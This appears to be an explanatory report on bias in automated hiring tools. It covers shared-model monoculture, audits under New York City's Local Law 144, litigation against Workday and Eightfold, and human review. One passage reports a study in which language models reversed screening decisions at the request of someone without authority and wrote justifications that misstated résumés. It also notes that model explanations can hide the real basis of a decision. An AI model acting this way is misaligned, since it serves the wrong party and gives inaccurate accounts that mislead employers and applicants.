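Even if a tool is fairer than the average recruiter, it may do more harm to the people it gets wrong, because many employers can use the same one. Suppose a qualified payroll applicant applies to ten employers, each of which has a 0.3 probability of rejecting her. If they decide independently, the probability that all ten reject her is:

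0.3¹⁰ ≈ 0.000006, or about 6 in a million

If ten employers use the same tool with the same cut-off, and the tool always gives the same answer to the same application, an applicant who sends all ten the same application will get the same decision from each. If the probability that one employer rejects her is 0.3, the probability that all ten do is also 0.3.

On average, qualified applicants pass at seven of the ten employers whether the employers share a screening tool or decide independently. Each employer's selection rates and impact ratios could also stay the same, so an audit of one employer would not detect the difference. But when all ten share the tool, three in ten qualified applicants are rejected everywhere. Partial sharing also raises the probability of being rejected everywhere. If six employers share the tool and the other four decide independently, that probability is 0.3 ×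 0.3⁴, or about 1 in 400.

The comparison with ten independent decisions is idealized, because recruiters at different companies read the same résumé and may have the same prejudices. Kline and colleagues couldn't rule out that all 108 companies favored White names at least slightly. But the size of the gap varied so much that a Black applicant who failed at one company could have nearly the same chance as a White applicant at another. If those companies shared a screening tool, the applicant could face the same bias at all of them. However, a vendor that corrects a biased model can correct it for every client at once.

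*Picking on the Same Person* (2022), an earlier paper by Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, proposes measuring the problem by dividing the share of people who fail everywhere by the share expected if the decisions were independent. A result above 1 means that more people fail everywhere than would by chance. In the payroll example, the figure for ten employers with one tool is about 50,000. Real tools will rarely produce such an extreme figure. Pymetrics's clients, for instance, have separate models, but the vendor reuses game results, so playing badly on one day may hurt an applicant's chances at several employers.

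Sharing a model can hurt employers as well. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021), Kleinberg and Raghavan model two employers hiring in turn from the same pool. Each can rank the applicants with a shared algorithm or with its own less accurate recruiter. If both use the algorithm, the second employer repeats the algorithm's mistakes, whereas an independent recruiter might have noticed a good applicant the algorithm ranked too low. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that each employer can be better off using the algorithm whatever the other does, even though together they make worse hires than if both had used their recruiters.

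### What applicants prefer

Applicants often dislike automated hiring, but they may object more to the format than to the algorithm. Avery and colleagues randomly assigned applicants different next steps. Of those who only had to confirm their interest, 85% continued, compared with 68% of those asked to do a live video interview and 40% of those asked to record an interview with no interviewer present. Telling people that AI rather than a human would assess the recording lowered completion by another 3 points, which could be due to chance. The applicants who dropped out included well-qualified ones.

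In a separate survey, 606 people with relevant skills each considered an invitation to either a recorded or a live interview. They rated recorded interviews 6.6 out of 10 for fairness and live interviews 7.8. They also assumed that the employer had invited more people to recorded interviews and that their own chances were therefore lower.

Women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete a recorded interview, but equally likely to confirm their interest when there was no interview. An employer that used the platform would therefore lose some women before the AI could score them. The scoring had a larger effect in the opposite direction. Recorded interviews raised men's share of the applicants who continued by about 5 points, but men's share of the AI's top quarter was about 15 points lower than their share of the recruiters' top quarter.

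Other applicants choose software. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, 78% of those who had the choice picked the AI interviewer, which, unlike a recording, could respond to them. In Pethig and Kroenung's *Biased Humans, (Un)Biased Algorithms?* (2022), unemployed women chose whether an algorithm or a person would evaluate their employment potential. They were more likely to choose the algorithm when the alternative was a man than when it was a woman. A further study linked this to a belief that the algorithm would be more objective than a man.

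## Why applicants, employers and vendors cannot see the bias

An applicant who prefers software because she expects it to be objective usually cannot check whether it is. Researchers have measured hiring bias by obtaining every applicant's result or by running the same model thousands of times. In ordinary hiring, several parties each hold part of the information needed to measure bias, and Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that none of them can see the whole system.

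| Party | Usually knows | Usually doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Her own application and the outcome | Her score, the cut-off, how others fared |
| Employer | The scores, its own settings, whom it hired | How the model arrives at a score |
| Vendor | The model and its training data | Each client's settings and final hires |
| Auditor | What the employer or vendor hands over | Everything else |

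### What each party can find out

Suppose the payroll applicant gets a rejection email five minutes after applying. The speed suggests that software rejected her, but she doesn't learn her score, the cut-off or which line of her résumé counted against her. Even if she knew her score, she couldn't detect discrimination without knowing how other applicants did.

An applicant may not know which tool assessed her. In *Mobley v. Workday*, Workday, the vendor, argued that two of its scoring features used materially different algorithms, so the case should cover only people scored by one of them. HR Dive reported that the judge included people scored by either feature and ordered Workday to provide a list, which no applicant could have compiled, of the employers that had enabled the disputed feature.

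Some states are starting to require employers to disclose more about their use of AI. Illinois employers have had to tell applicants since January 2026 when they use AI in hiring decisions, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026). From October 2027, Connecticut will require a notice that names the tool and describes what personal data it uses and how. A rejected applicant would know what to ask about, but the notice doesn't have to include her score.

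An employer that has recorded applicants' race and sex can calculate each group's selection rate without understanding the model, but it can't see the cause of any gap. Sharma and Molamohammadi report that vendors often give employers high-level summaries instead of detailed documentation. When people apply through a platform such as LinkedIn or Indeed, the platform may hold applicant data that the employer needs for an audit, with no obligation to share it.

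A vendor can inspect and rerun its model, but it may not know that one client set the cut-off at 50 and another at 65, or whom either client hired. How much vendors know varies a lot. Pymetrics held results for 156 employers. Eightfold, which two applicants are suing, advertises that it trains its model on data showing who got interviews, offers or jobs, according to the *Kistler et al. v. Eightfold AI Inc. Complaint* (2026). A vendor that trains on such data can't easily claim to be unaware of hiring outcomes.

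Auditors depend on employers and vendors for access. Sharma and Molamohammadi note that New York City's audit law lets vendors decline to take part by citing trade secrets. An auditor who receives only a table of selection rates can check the arithmetic, but not whether the table leaves people out. Regulators have a similar problem because they mostly check documents and audit reports rather than the systems themselves.

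### How acceptable parts can make a biased system

Sharma and Molamohammadi mainly argue that bias can come from how components interact, so separate tests of each component can miss it. Their example is a parser, a ranking model and a cut-off, but they give no figures.

Suppose the payroll employer buys a parser from one vendor and a ranking model from another, and sets the cut-off itself. The applicants are 1,000 men and 1,000 women with the same range of experience. The parser reads ten fields on each résumé and loses one of them on 30% of men's résumés and 30% of women's. Its vendor can therefore truthfully report that it gets 97% of fields right for both sexes. But the lost field is the postal address on men's résumés and the job held before a career break on women's. The ranking model does not use addresses, but it deducts 20 points for a missing job.

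The vendor tested the ranking model on correct records, where men's and women's scores had the same distribution. The employer used those records to choose a cut-off score of 60, which half of the men and half of the women met.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Parser alone: fields read correctly | 97% | 97% |
| Ranking model alone: average score on correct records | 57 | 57 |
| Cut-off alone: share passing on correct records | 50% | 50% |
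| Whole system: share passing | 50% | 38% |

Of the 500 women who should pass, 400 have correct scores between 60 and 79, so losing 20 points puts them below the cut-off. This happens to 30% of them:

Women who pass: 500 − 0.3 × 400 = 380

Impact ratio: 38% ÷ 50% = 0.76

The system fails the four-fifths rule, although every part passed its own test. The errors would have mattered less if the employer had set the cut-off at 40, which 800 applicants of each sex would meet on correct records. Only the 300 women with correct scores between 40 and 59 would have been at risk of being wrongly rejected, so 710 women would have passed, and the impact ratio would have been 0.89.

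Any of the three companies could fix this. The parser's vendor could stop it from omitting jobs listed on résumés, the other vendor could stop its model from treating a missing job as missing experience, and the employer could lower the cut-off. But each has a test result showing that its own part works. The employer can't change either vendor's model, the vendors can't change the employer's settings, and Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that nothing obliges them to coordinate. The companies may also have different fairness goals. One vendor might remove protected traits, the other might try to equalize selection rates, and the employer might check only the four-fifths rule.

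Nobody knows how often this happens. Sharma and Molamohammadi reviewed published research and read three laws, including a Colorado law that the state has since replaced. They didn't test a hiring system or count how many employers combine components from several vendors. Some of the work they cite contains measurements, but their point about interacting components is an argument about what can go wrong.

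They also make a stronger claim, that no single party could see enough to audit the whole system even if everyone cooperated. The payroll example suggests otherwise. An auditor with full access could run the 2,000 résumés through the system, then correct the parser's output by hand and run them again. The gap would disappear, showing that the parser's errors caused it. Real systems have more parts and messier errors, but in a case like this the main obstacle would be getting the companies to cooperate.

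### Reasons that don't explain the decision

A language model can write a reason beside every score, but that reason may not reveal bias. The model produces it as it produces any other text, by predicting words that plausibly follow. Most résumés have some real shortcoming, and the model can plausibly cite it whether or not it affected the decision. Karvonen and Marks found racial gaps in models' hiring decisions, but the models' explanations never mentioned race.

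Suppose a man and a woman apply for the payroll job, and neither has used the employer's accounting program. The tool rejects the woman and lists her inexperience with the program as the reason. It passes the man and lists a certificate that she also holds. Both explanations are accurate about the résumés, but only someone who compared the two applications could tell that the accounting program wasn't the whole reason for her rejection.

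Roy and colleagues measured only whether a model's justification fitted its decision and the résumé. They compared ordinary assessments by four language models with assessments of the same résumés made while someone without the authority to do so asked for the opposite decision. The model reversed its decision in 93 of 2,191 comparisons, and in all 93 the justification had a new problem, such as recording a missing qualification as present. In the 2,098 comparisons where the decision stayed the same, new problems appeared in only 8 (0.4%), five from MiniMax-M3 and three from DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

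The abstract's claim that decisions and justifications often diverge is too strong as a description of normal screening. The result for reversed decisions was almost inevitable, because the résumé hadn't changed and a justification that fitted a rejection could hardly fit an acceptance as well. The 0.4% counts only problems that appeared after the request, so it isn't the error rate for ordinary screening either. The test also couldn't have caught the payroll tool's accurate but misleading explanation. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't establish whether explanations reflect a model's internal reasoning.

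### Trade secrets, old versions and missing data

An investigator can get around a misleading explanation by resubmitting the application with one detail changed, but this requires access to the model. Vendors often refuse access on the grounds that the model is a trade secret. They have a real interest in keeping competitors from copying it, but an applicant can't copy a model from her own score, and an auditor can sign a confidentiality agreement. A vendor can also disclose much about its method without giving away the model. The *Kistler* complaint relies largely on Eightfold's own engineering blog, marketing material and patent to describe how the company's scoring works.

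The tester also needs the version of the model that made the decision. Sharma and Molamohammadi warn that vendors may not keep old versions of their models and that employers may not record their settings. Discrimination cases are slow, and in *Mobley*, which began in February 2023, the two sides were still exchanging evidence in mid-2026. After that long, a vendor that had kept only its current model couldn't show how the earlier one had treated applicants.

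Software leaves a better record than a recruiter only if someone keeps it. Sharma and Molamohammadi recommend recording the version, settings and cut-off behind each decision, and any manual override. Roy and colleagues also recommend that the record distinguish applicants who met a requirement from those for whom an administrator waived it. Otherwise, a reviewer can't tell whether someone advanced because of her qualifications, an exception or a mistake.

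An employer whose impact ratio falls may also be unable to tell whether the vendor changed the model or different people applied, as Sharma and Molamohammadi point out.

To check for bias, someone with the right model and complete results still needs to know which group each applicant belonged to. Vendors may lack reliable data on this, or have no legal right to use applicants' data when developing a model. A vendor that collects no information about race can truthfully say that its tool isn't given an applicant's race, but it also can't tell whether the tool passes Black applicants at a lower rate than others.

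### The suit against Eightfold

A lawsuit filed in January 2026 tests whether applicants already have a legal right to see and correct their scores. Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik are suing Eightfold under California laws and the related Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 federal law that covers credit reports and background checks. Kistler has about 19 years' experience in product and project management. In December 2025 she applied for jobs at PayPal through a web address that included Eightfold's name, and PayPal didn't interview her. National Law Review quotes her as telling the *New York Times*, "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issues."

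According to the *Kistler* complaint, Eightfold gives each applicant a "Match Score" from 0 to 5, in half-point steps. The model compares the applicant's skills and job titles with what the employer wants, predicts her future job titles and compares her with high-performing employees in the role. The plaintiffs also allege that Eightfold collects social media profiles, location data and internet activity records, and that employers typically look only at applicants with high scores. No court has ruled on whether any of this is true.

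If the law applies, an employer would have to tell applicants in a separate document that it was obtaining a report on them, and get their permission. Before rejecting an applicant because of the report, the employer would have to give her a copy. She could also ask Eightfold what information it held and where it came from, and have errors investigated. The plaintiffs need to prove only that Eightfold produced "consumer reports" without following these procedures, not that the scores are biased.

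Whether the law covers Eightfold may depend largely on where its data come from. Eightfold argues that it makes software that lets employers analyze consumer-provided information for their own use, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). It also denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources or selling reports, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026). The plaintiffs reply that Eightfold's own privacy policy lists LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow as sources. Federal guidance from 2024 supported their reading by suggesting that the law could cover a company that scores workers using data from sources other than the employer receiving the score. The Trump administration rescinded that guidance in 2025, but the law hasn't changed.

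TechTarget's opinion article *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* (2026) objects that the plaintiffs are using a decades-old law to make courts settle a question that legislators should decide. The law's age is a weak objection by itself, because the *Kistler* complaint quotes the 1970 congressional debate, which already mentioned "computerized data banks." It is less clear whether a prediction of how well someone fits one job counts as a report about that person.

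Eightfold moved the case to federal court and asked the court to dismiss it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers heard arguments on August 4, 2026, and had not ruled when Epstein Becker Green described the case around early September.

A win for the plaintiffs would help applicants correct errors more than it would help them detect bias. Kistler could have a wrong job title fixed, but she would find it harder to dispute a label such as "introvert," which Akin's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) mentions in its summary of the case. She would also see only her own file, so she couldn't tell whether Eightfold scored women lower than men. Applicants could start to make that comparison if many of them obtained and pooled their files.

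### Concealment and ignorance

Critics who say that screening software hides bias often confuse withholding information with not having it. An employer that withholds an applicant's score from her is concealing information, whatever its reasons, and so is a vendor that refuses to let an auditor examine its model. But a vendor that never learns whom its clients hired has nothing to conceal, and neither does the parser's vendor in the payroll example, whose test gave no sign of a problem. A misleading explanation from a language model isn't concealment in the ordinary sense either, if nobody at the employer or the vendor knows the real reason for the decision.

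A company that could check for bias but doesn't is harder to classify. An employer that has every applicant's sex and result can calculate an impact ratio in minutes. If it doesn't because it would rather not know, it is not simply ignorant.

Companies have legal reasons both to test their hiring tools for bias and to avoid testing them. Any disparity they find could become evidence against them. Epstein Becker Green reports that in May 2026, a magistrate judge in the *Mobley* case held that attorney-client privilege may protect some bias-testing data that Workday prepared at its lawyers' direction, though not the underlying facts about how its tools performed. This protection may encourage companies to test, but it can also keep the results from applicants, who would have to repeat the analysis themselves. Under California rules in effect since October 2025, agencies investigating a complaint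 about automated hiring can consider evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, so an employer that never tested may have to explain why.

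## What required bias audits have revealed

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began enforcing in July 2023, bars employers from using certain screening tools unless an independent auditor has compared the results by race and sex within the past year. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, call New York the first jurisdiction in the world to require such bias audits of commercial software. Few employers have published an audit, and the published audits often can't show how a tool treats the employer's own applicants.

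### What the law requires

The law covers automated employment decision tools, which the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *DCWP AEDT FAQ* defines as computer-based tools that use techniques such as machine learning, statistical modeling or data analytics. They must also produce a simplified output, such as a score or ranking, and "substantially assist or replace" a person's judgment. A plain age limit like the one iTutorGroup allegedly programmed would probably not count. The law applies only to jobs in New York City and remote jobs that report mainly to an office there.

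The employer must make sure the tool has been audited, even if it rents the tool from a vendor. The auditor cannot have a financial stake in the company or the result. The vendor often holds the data, so the city lets it give an auditor records from several employers at once.

For a tool that passes or rejects applicants, the auditor calculates selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race and by the two combined, so Black women, for example, have their own figure. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor instead uses the scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

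Two groups can have similar scoring rates despite a large gap near the top of the ranking. Suppose the payroll tool scores 100 men and 100 women, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median. The women's impact ratio for scoring is 48 ÷ 52, or 0.92. If the employer interviews only the top 20, 14 men and 6 women, their ratio for interviews is 6 ÷ 14, or 0.43. For a scoring tool, the law requires only the scoring ratio.

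The employer must post a summary of the results on its website. It may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, but it must give the number of applicants whose race or sex is unknown. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 can keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply.

According to DCI Consulting's *NYC Local Law 144*, applicants must also receive a notice describing the qualifications and characteristics the tool evaluates, the type and source of the data, the data retention policy, and how to request an alternative process or an accommodation. The employer doesn't have to grant an alternative unless another law requires one, for example because of a disability.

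An employer that breaks the law faces a penalty of $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one continuing violation would cost $547,500 a year. Wright and colleagues point out that the law doesn't specify whether each tool, applicant or job posting counts as a separate violation. The law also gives applicants no right to sue.

### Deciding that the law does not apply

Under the city's rules, a tool "substantially assists" a decision only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including a person's judgment.

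Whether an employer needs a bias audit depends on how much weight it gives a model's score relative to other criteria. Suppose two employers use the same payroll model to choose interviewees. An employer that gives the score 50% of the weight and a recruiter's rating 30% needs an audit, but one that gives the score 40% and the rating 45% does not, even if the model is equally biased at both. In *New York lawmakers aim to close loopholes*, the law firm Fisher Phillips advises that an employer can properly consider itself outside the law if human managers play the predominant role, and describes state bills that would close this gap.

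The weights may not describe what happens in practice. A recruiter who reads only the 50 highest-scoring applications out of 2,000 has arguably relied on the score alone to reject the other 1,950. But the employer could base its description of the process on the 50 that were read, for which the recruiter's opinion counted most. Wright and colleagues note that the law offers no formal way to challenge an employer's decision that its tool is exempt.

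### How few employers posted audits

In October and November 2023, 155 student investigators searched for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues confirmed 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 (about 5%) had posted an audit.

The other 95% didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used a covered tool, some may have judged theirs exempt, and some may have posted a report where the students couldn't find it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", because outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit is a violation. The researchers also wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. The sample came mostly from employers that hire Cornell graduates, so the results may not hold for warehouse or retail jobs. The students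 didn't submit applications, so they would have missed any notice that employers sent only to applicants.

Several employers had posted the same report, which left 13 different ones, and only nine of their 386 impact ratios were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues for a companion study, *Auditing Work* (2024), described worse results. According to Wright and colleagues' summary, they said that many tools on the market, and perhaps most, fail the four-fifths rule. Several had clients that paid for an audit of a covered tool and then declined to post it. Interviews can't establish how often this happens, but selective publication would explain why the published results look better than the ones auditors described. One employer had taken down a report with low ratios before the students began searching.

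Wright and colleagues argue that employers have a reason to withhold bad audit results, because a discrimination suit based on them could cost much more than the city's fines. One case they cite, iTutorGroup's, doesn't support this well, because its $365,000 settlement was less than the maximum fine for a year. The argument is stronger if employers don't expect the city to fine them.

### What the published audits contain

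The city keeps no central register of audits, so Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours for *Auditing the Audits* looking for every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, and only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

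That seems to contradict the nine low ratios out of 386, but the two studies counted different things. The 13 earlier reports contained about 30 ratios each. If nine low ratios were scattered among 13 reports at random, the chance that any given report had at least one would be:

1 − (12 ÷ 13)⁹ ≈ 0.51

Audits therefore often include at least one low ratio, even when few of their ratios are low. Low ratios for small groups can also occur by chance, and the law doesn't require a significance test. The 53% isn't an estimate of the share of tools that discriminate.

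Missing data is a more serious problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and in several it was unknown for far more applicants than it was known for. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If a group has n known applicants, s of whom passed, and another x applicants' group is unknown, the group's true selection rate must be between these limits:

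s ÷ (n + x) and (s + x) ÷ (n + x)

Suppose the payroll tool passes 25% of men and 24% of women (48 of 200), a ratio of 0.96, but another 100 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 100 were women who failed, the women's selection rate would be 48 ÷ 300, or 16%, and the ratio would be 0.64. If all 100 were women who passed, the women's rate would be 49%, almost twice the men's.

Among the real audits that disclosed how many applicants were missing, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the known applicants, the figure fell to 28%.

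Sixteen percent of the audit reports used test data instead of data from real applicants. The law allows this when there isn't enough historical data. In at least one case, the auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the audit couldn't reveal anything about the tool.

Historical data can also be uninformative about a particular employer. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted audits of tools from the vendor HireVue that seemed to include results from the same analyses. The law allows employers to pool data, but readers often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit. The researchers couldn't identify the job in 62% of the audits.

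### What the city missed

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement of Local Law 144. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the review called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized how the department handled complaints and checked compliance. RiskTemplate's compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff found 17 instances of potential non-compliance among 32 companies, where the city had found one.

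These were only potential violations, and the vague definition of a covered tool makes it hard to predict how many the city could prove. But the difference shows that officials could have found more even under the existing law. The department had particular trouble when employers disclosed no AI use and posted no audit, according to the Comptroller's announcement (reposted by 100 Percent Bronx, 2025), and these are the employers that null compliance protects.

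The department promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. DCI sells these audits, so it would benefit from stricter enforcement.

In 2026 the department got a new commissioner, Sam Levine, a former head of consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that it also has more money, more staff and a new Research and Analytics Division. Algorithmic decision-making is among the department's priorities, although its recent initiatives have focused more on pricing, subscriptions and customer service. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported in October that Levine's AI strategy emphasized enforcing existing laws.

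This gives the department more capacity to enforce Local Law 144 but isn't evidence that it has done so. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action under the law when they published their study in June 2025.

### An audit that a vendor passed

Some vendors have invited audits that the law did not require. Pymetrics, which sells game-based tests, funded an audit of its central claim about fairness. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process*, by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, describes the company's claim that it checked its models against the four-fifths rule before clients used them and retrained them if necessary. Pymetrics employees introduced the researchers to the system and helped them with the code.

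*Can AI be Accountable?* (2025) presents the pymetrics audit as an example of accountability done well, and quotes the auditors' conclusion that the company "passed the audit, subject to the qualifications and limitations we state". The researchers had much better access than most auditors get. But the academic paper about the audit, Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues' *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, had eight authors, four of whom worked for pymetrics. The audit examined how the company built its models, seven of which the researchers inspected, but didn't examine how real applicants fared. Passing the four-fifths rule also couldn't show that the games predicted job performance.

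Bommasani and colleagues later examined outcomes for real applicants between December 2018 and December 2022. Across all positions, pymetrics's models recommended 58.3% of White applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90. When the researchers analyzed each position separately, they found that the models had an adverse impact on Black applicants in 10.6% of positions and on Asian applicants in 5.3%. If the models had recommended the affected group for those positions at the same rate as the most successful group, about 41,000 more applications would have advanced.

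Both studies can be right, because a model can pass on the data used to test it and fail on the people who apply for a particular job. The later study's data is also incomplete, since about 60% of applicants didn't report their race.

Dunham (2026), in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*, quotes one of the later study's authors, Sarah Bana, on how combined figures can mislead. She imagines a model that selects too many members of one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers, the result might be:

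| | Black applicants who pass | White applicants who pass | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 60 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.75 |
| Finance job | 30 of 100 | 45 of 100 | 0.67 |
| Both jobs | 90 of 200 | 90 of 200 | 1.00 |

Each job fails the four-fifths rule, but the combined figures show no gap. Bana says the study found roughly this. But only 0.5% of positions in the study had an adverse impact on White applicants, so the combined figures probably hid the worst positions mainly by averaging them with positions where the gap was smaller, rather than by canceling them out with gaps in the other direction.

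Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors analyze each position separately. New York's guidance doesn't address this, and it gives an example of an audit that uses records from several employers. A tool with the same results as pymetrics's could therefore have a clean published audit.

### How a narrow audit becomes cover

According to Dunham, employers commonly ask whether a tool has been audited, receive a report that it passed, and move on. The auditor may have established only that no ratio in a pooled sample was below 0.8, but the employer may then tell applicants that the tool is unbiased.

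Gerchick and colleagues found that one vendor said its audit had ensured its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants. The researchers found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool.

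The employer may sincerely believe such a report. But an employer or vendor that wanted a favorable one could lawfully pool its data with other employers' data, leave out the smallest groups, or choose a period with better results. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the law lets companies exclude some historical data if they disclose it, and lets the auditor decide what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

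Even a careful audit under Local Law 144 covers only race and sex. Derek Mobley, who is suing Workday, alleges discrimination by race, age and disability. The audit wouldn't test for age or disability, so an employer that cited one would not be addressing an age complaint.

### Duties in the European Union and Colorado

New York's law places every duty on the employer. The European Union's AI Act and Colorado's original Artificial Intelligence Act divide duties between the company that builds a tool and the company that uses it. The EU's requirements for hiring software were due to apply from August 2026 and Colorado's from June 2026, but lawmakers have revised both timetables, and Colorado has replaced its law. The designs of the three laws can therefore be compared, but their results cannot yet. This table is based on the analysis by Sharma and Molamohammadi.

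| | New York City | EU AI Act | Colorado's original law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | No duties | Use representative data, document its sources, manage risks and have the tool assessed against the law's requirements | Document impact assessments and report discriminatory outcomes to the attorney general within 90 days |
| Employer | Get an independent audit each year, publish a summary and notify applicants | Ensure human oversight, monitor outcomes, assess impacts and notify applicants | Parallel duties to the vendor's |
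| Required measure of bias | Impact ratio | None specified | None specified |

The EU design has a clear advantage when the problem is in the model, which usually only the vendor can change. New York's advantage is that it requires a specific number that outsiders can compare with the four-fifths rule. An impact assessment with no required measure could be thorough, but it could also omit the comparison that would reveal a disparity.

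Dividing the duties doesn't guarantee that anyone tests the complete system. Sharma and Molamohammadi point out that a tool trained on one company's data may be biased when another company uses it on different applicants. The laws also handle updates poorly. The EU requires vendors to revise their risk management after a tool is "substantially modified" but doesn't define the phrase, and New York requires an audit only once a year.

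### Whether audits deter bias anyway

A defender of New York's law could reply that an audit can reduce bias even if nobody publishes it. An employer that pays for an audit learns the tool's impact ratios and may then fix the tool or stop using it. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had chosen not to use its tools for New York jobs to comply with the law. The researchers think the law is most likely to bring about change by making employers examine what their tools do.

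This is plausible, but an employer that gives up its tool hasn't necessarily reduced discrimination. Recruiters now screen its applicants. They may be more biased than the tool, and the employer doesn't have to publish their selection rates. Wright and colleagues argue that employers should also have to report results for the human alternative.

The published audits are inconclusive because employers have chosen which ones to post. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 follow-up reports for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the follow-up reports reused data from the same period, and without version numbers it was often unclear whether the tool had changed.

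Employers' own records could provide a better test. Researchers would need selection rates by race for jobs inside and outside New York, from before and after July 2023. If the impact ratio for Black applicants rose from 0.75 to 0.85 in New York and from 0.75 to 0.80 elsewhere, the law's estimated effect would be:

(0.85 − 0.75) − (0.80 − 0.75) = 0.05

This assumes that the ratios would have changed equally without the law. It would understate the law's effect if vendors responded by correcting their tools for every city. The records would also need to include employers that stopped using software, since the law may have affected them most.

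Researchers could repeat Kline and colleagues' experiment without employers' cooperation. The original ended before New York City passed the law, so if enough of its applications went to jobs there, a new round could show whether the callback gap had narrowed more in the city than elsewhere.

Researchers would also need the unpublished audits to find out whether the audits made the difference. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that future laws require employers to submit audits to the enforcement agency in a standard format, with a version number for each tool. If employers had to submit every audit they paid for, with counts for each position, researchers could check whether employers with bad results changed their tools, dropped them or kept using them unchanged.

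## Whether human review corrects the tool

Employers and vendors often answer criticism of a screening tool by saying that a person makes the final decision. Recruiters told Surati and colleagues the same, and one said, "I'm the deciding factor, right?" Lawmakers also rely on this idea, since Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires people to oversee high-risk systems. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging such oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. A reviewer fails that test if she only confirms the tool's decisions or replaces its mistakes with her own.

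### The applicants nobody reviews

Suppose 500 men and 500 women apply for the payroll job, and 50 in each group would be excellent at it. The tool ranks all 1,000, but the recruiter sees only the top 50: 30 of the excellent men, 15 of the excellent women and 5 weaker applicants. If she is fair and never misjudges anyone, she rejects the 5 weaker applicants and interviews the 30 men and 15 women.

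The reviewer has now rejected everyone the tool passed by mistake. But 30 of the 50 excellent men (60%) got an interview, compared with 15 of the 50 excellent women (30%), an impact ratio of 0.50. The other 20 excellent men and 35 excellent women are among the 950 applicants she never saw. She could equalize the numbers only by turning away 15 excellent men, which wouldn't get any more women an interview.

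She also has little reason to suspect a problem. Nine in ten of the applicants she saw were excellent, so the tool looks accurate. She may notice that most of them were men, but she can't tell whether that's because fewer women applied. Reading the other 950 applications at a minute each would take her almost 16 hours, and the employer probably bought the tool to avoid that.

Some recruiters don't check the tool's decisions even when they could. One recruiter Surati and colleagues interviewed used an internal tool to filter candidates and said she didn't necessarily have to double-check whom it filtered out. Another used an AI agent that approved about 15% of candidates, and said she could "almost blindly" move them on to an interview. She still felt in control because the bot would do only what she told it to.

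A final review can also come too late to catch a mistake in the criteria. A recruitment director said his team had used an AI-written scoring guide without checking it properly. Its seventh item didn't belong, and nobody noticed until candidates had been through interviews that never covered it.

### How closely people follow a biased recommendation

Applicants the reviewer does see may not get an independent judgment either. The score can act as an anchor, a starting point that pulls the reviewer's judgment toward it, and a hurried reviewer has less opportunity to move away from it.

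In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) measured this effect in an experiment with 528 people in the United States. Participants completed 1,526 screening tasks for 16 occupations, half well paid and half poorly paid. In each task, they had four minutes to choose three of five candidates to interview. Four candidates were qualified: two were White, and two were Black, Hispanic or Asian, depending on the participant's experimental group. The fifth was clearly unqualified. The names and student organizations on the résumés signaled race. Other people had rated the qualified candidates' work histories as similar in quality.

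Anyone who avoided the unqualified candidate therefore had to choose more people of one race than the other. Participants first screened without AI, then did three tasks with recommendations from a simulated AI. It was neutral in one task, moderately biased in another and completely biased in a third, where it recommended both candidates of one race and neither of the other. The researchers based the moderate bias on tests of real models, and also reversed its direction for some participants. These are the results for the well-paid jobs:

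| AI recommendations | How often the AI favored White candidates | How often participants chose more White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Complete bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderate bias toward the other group | 26% | 25% |
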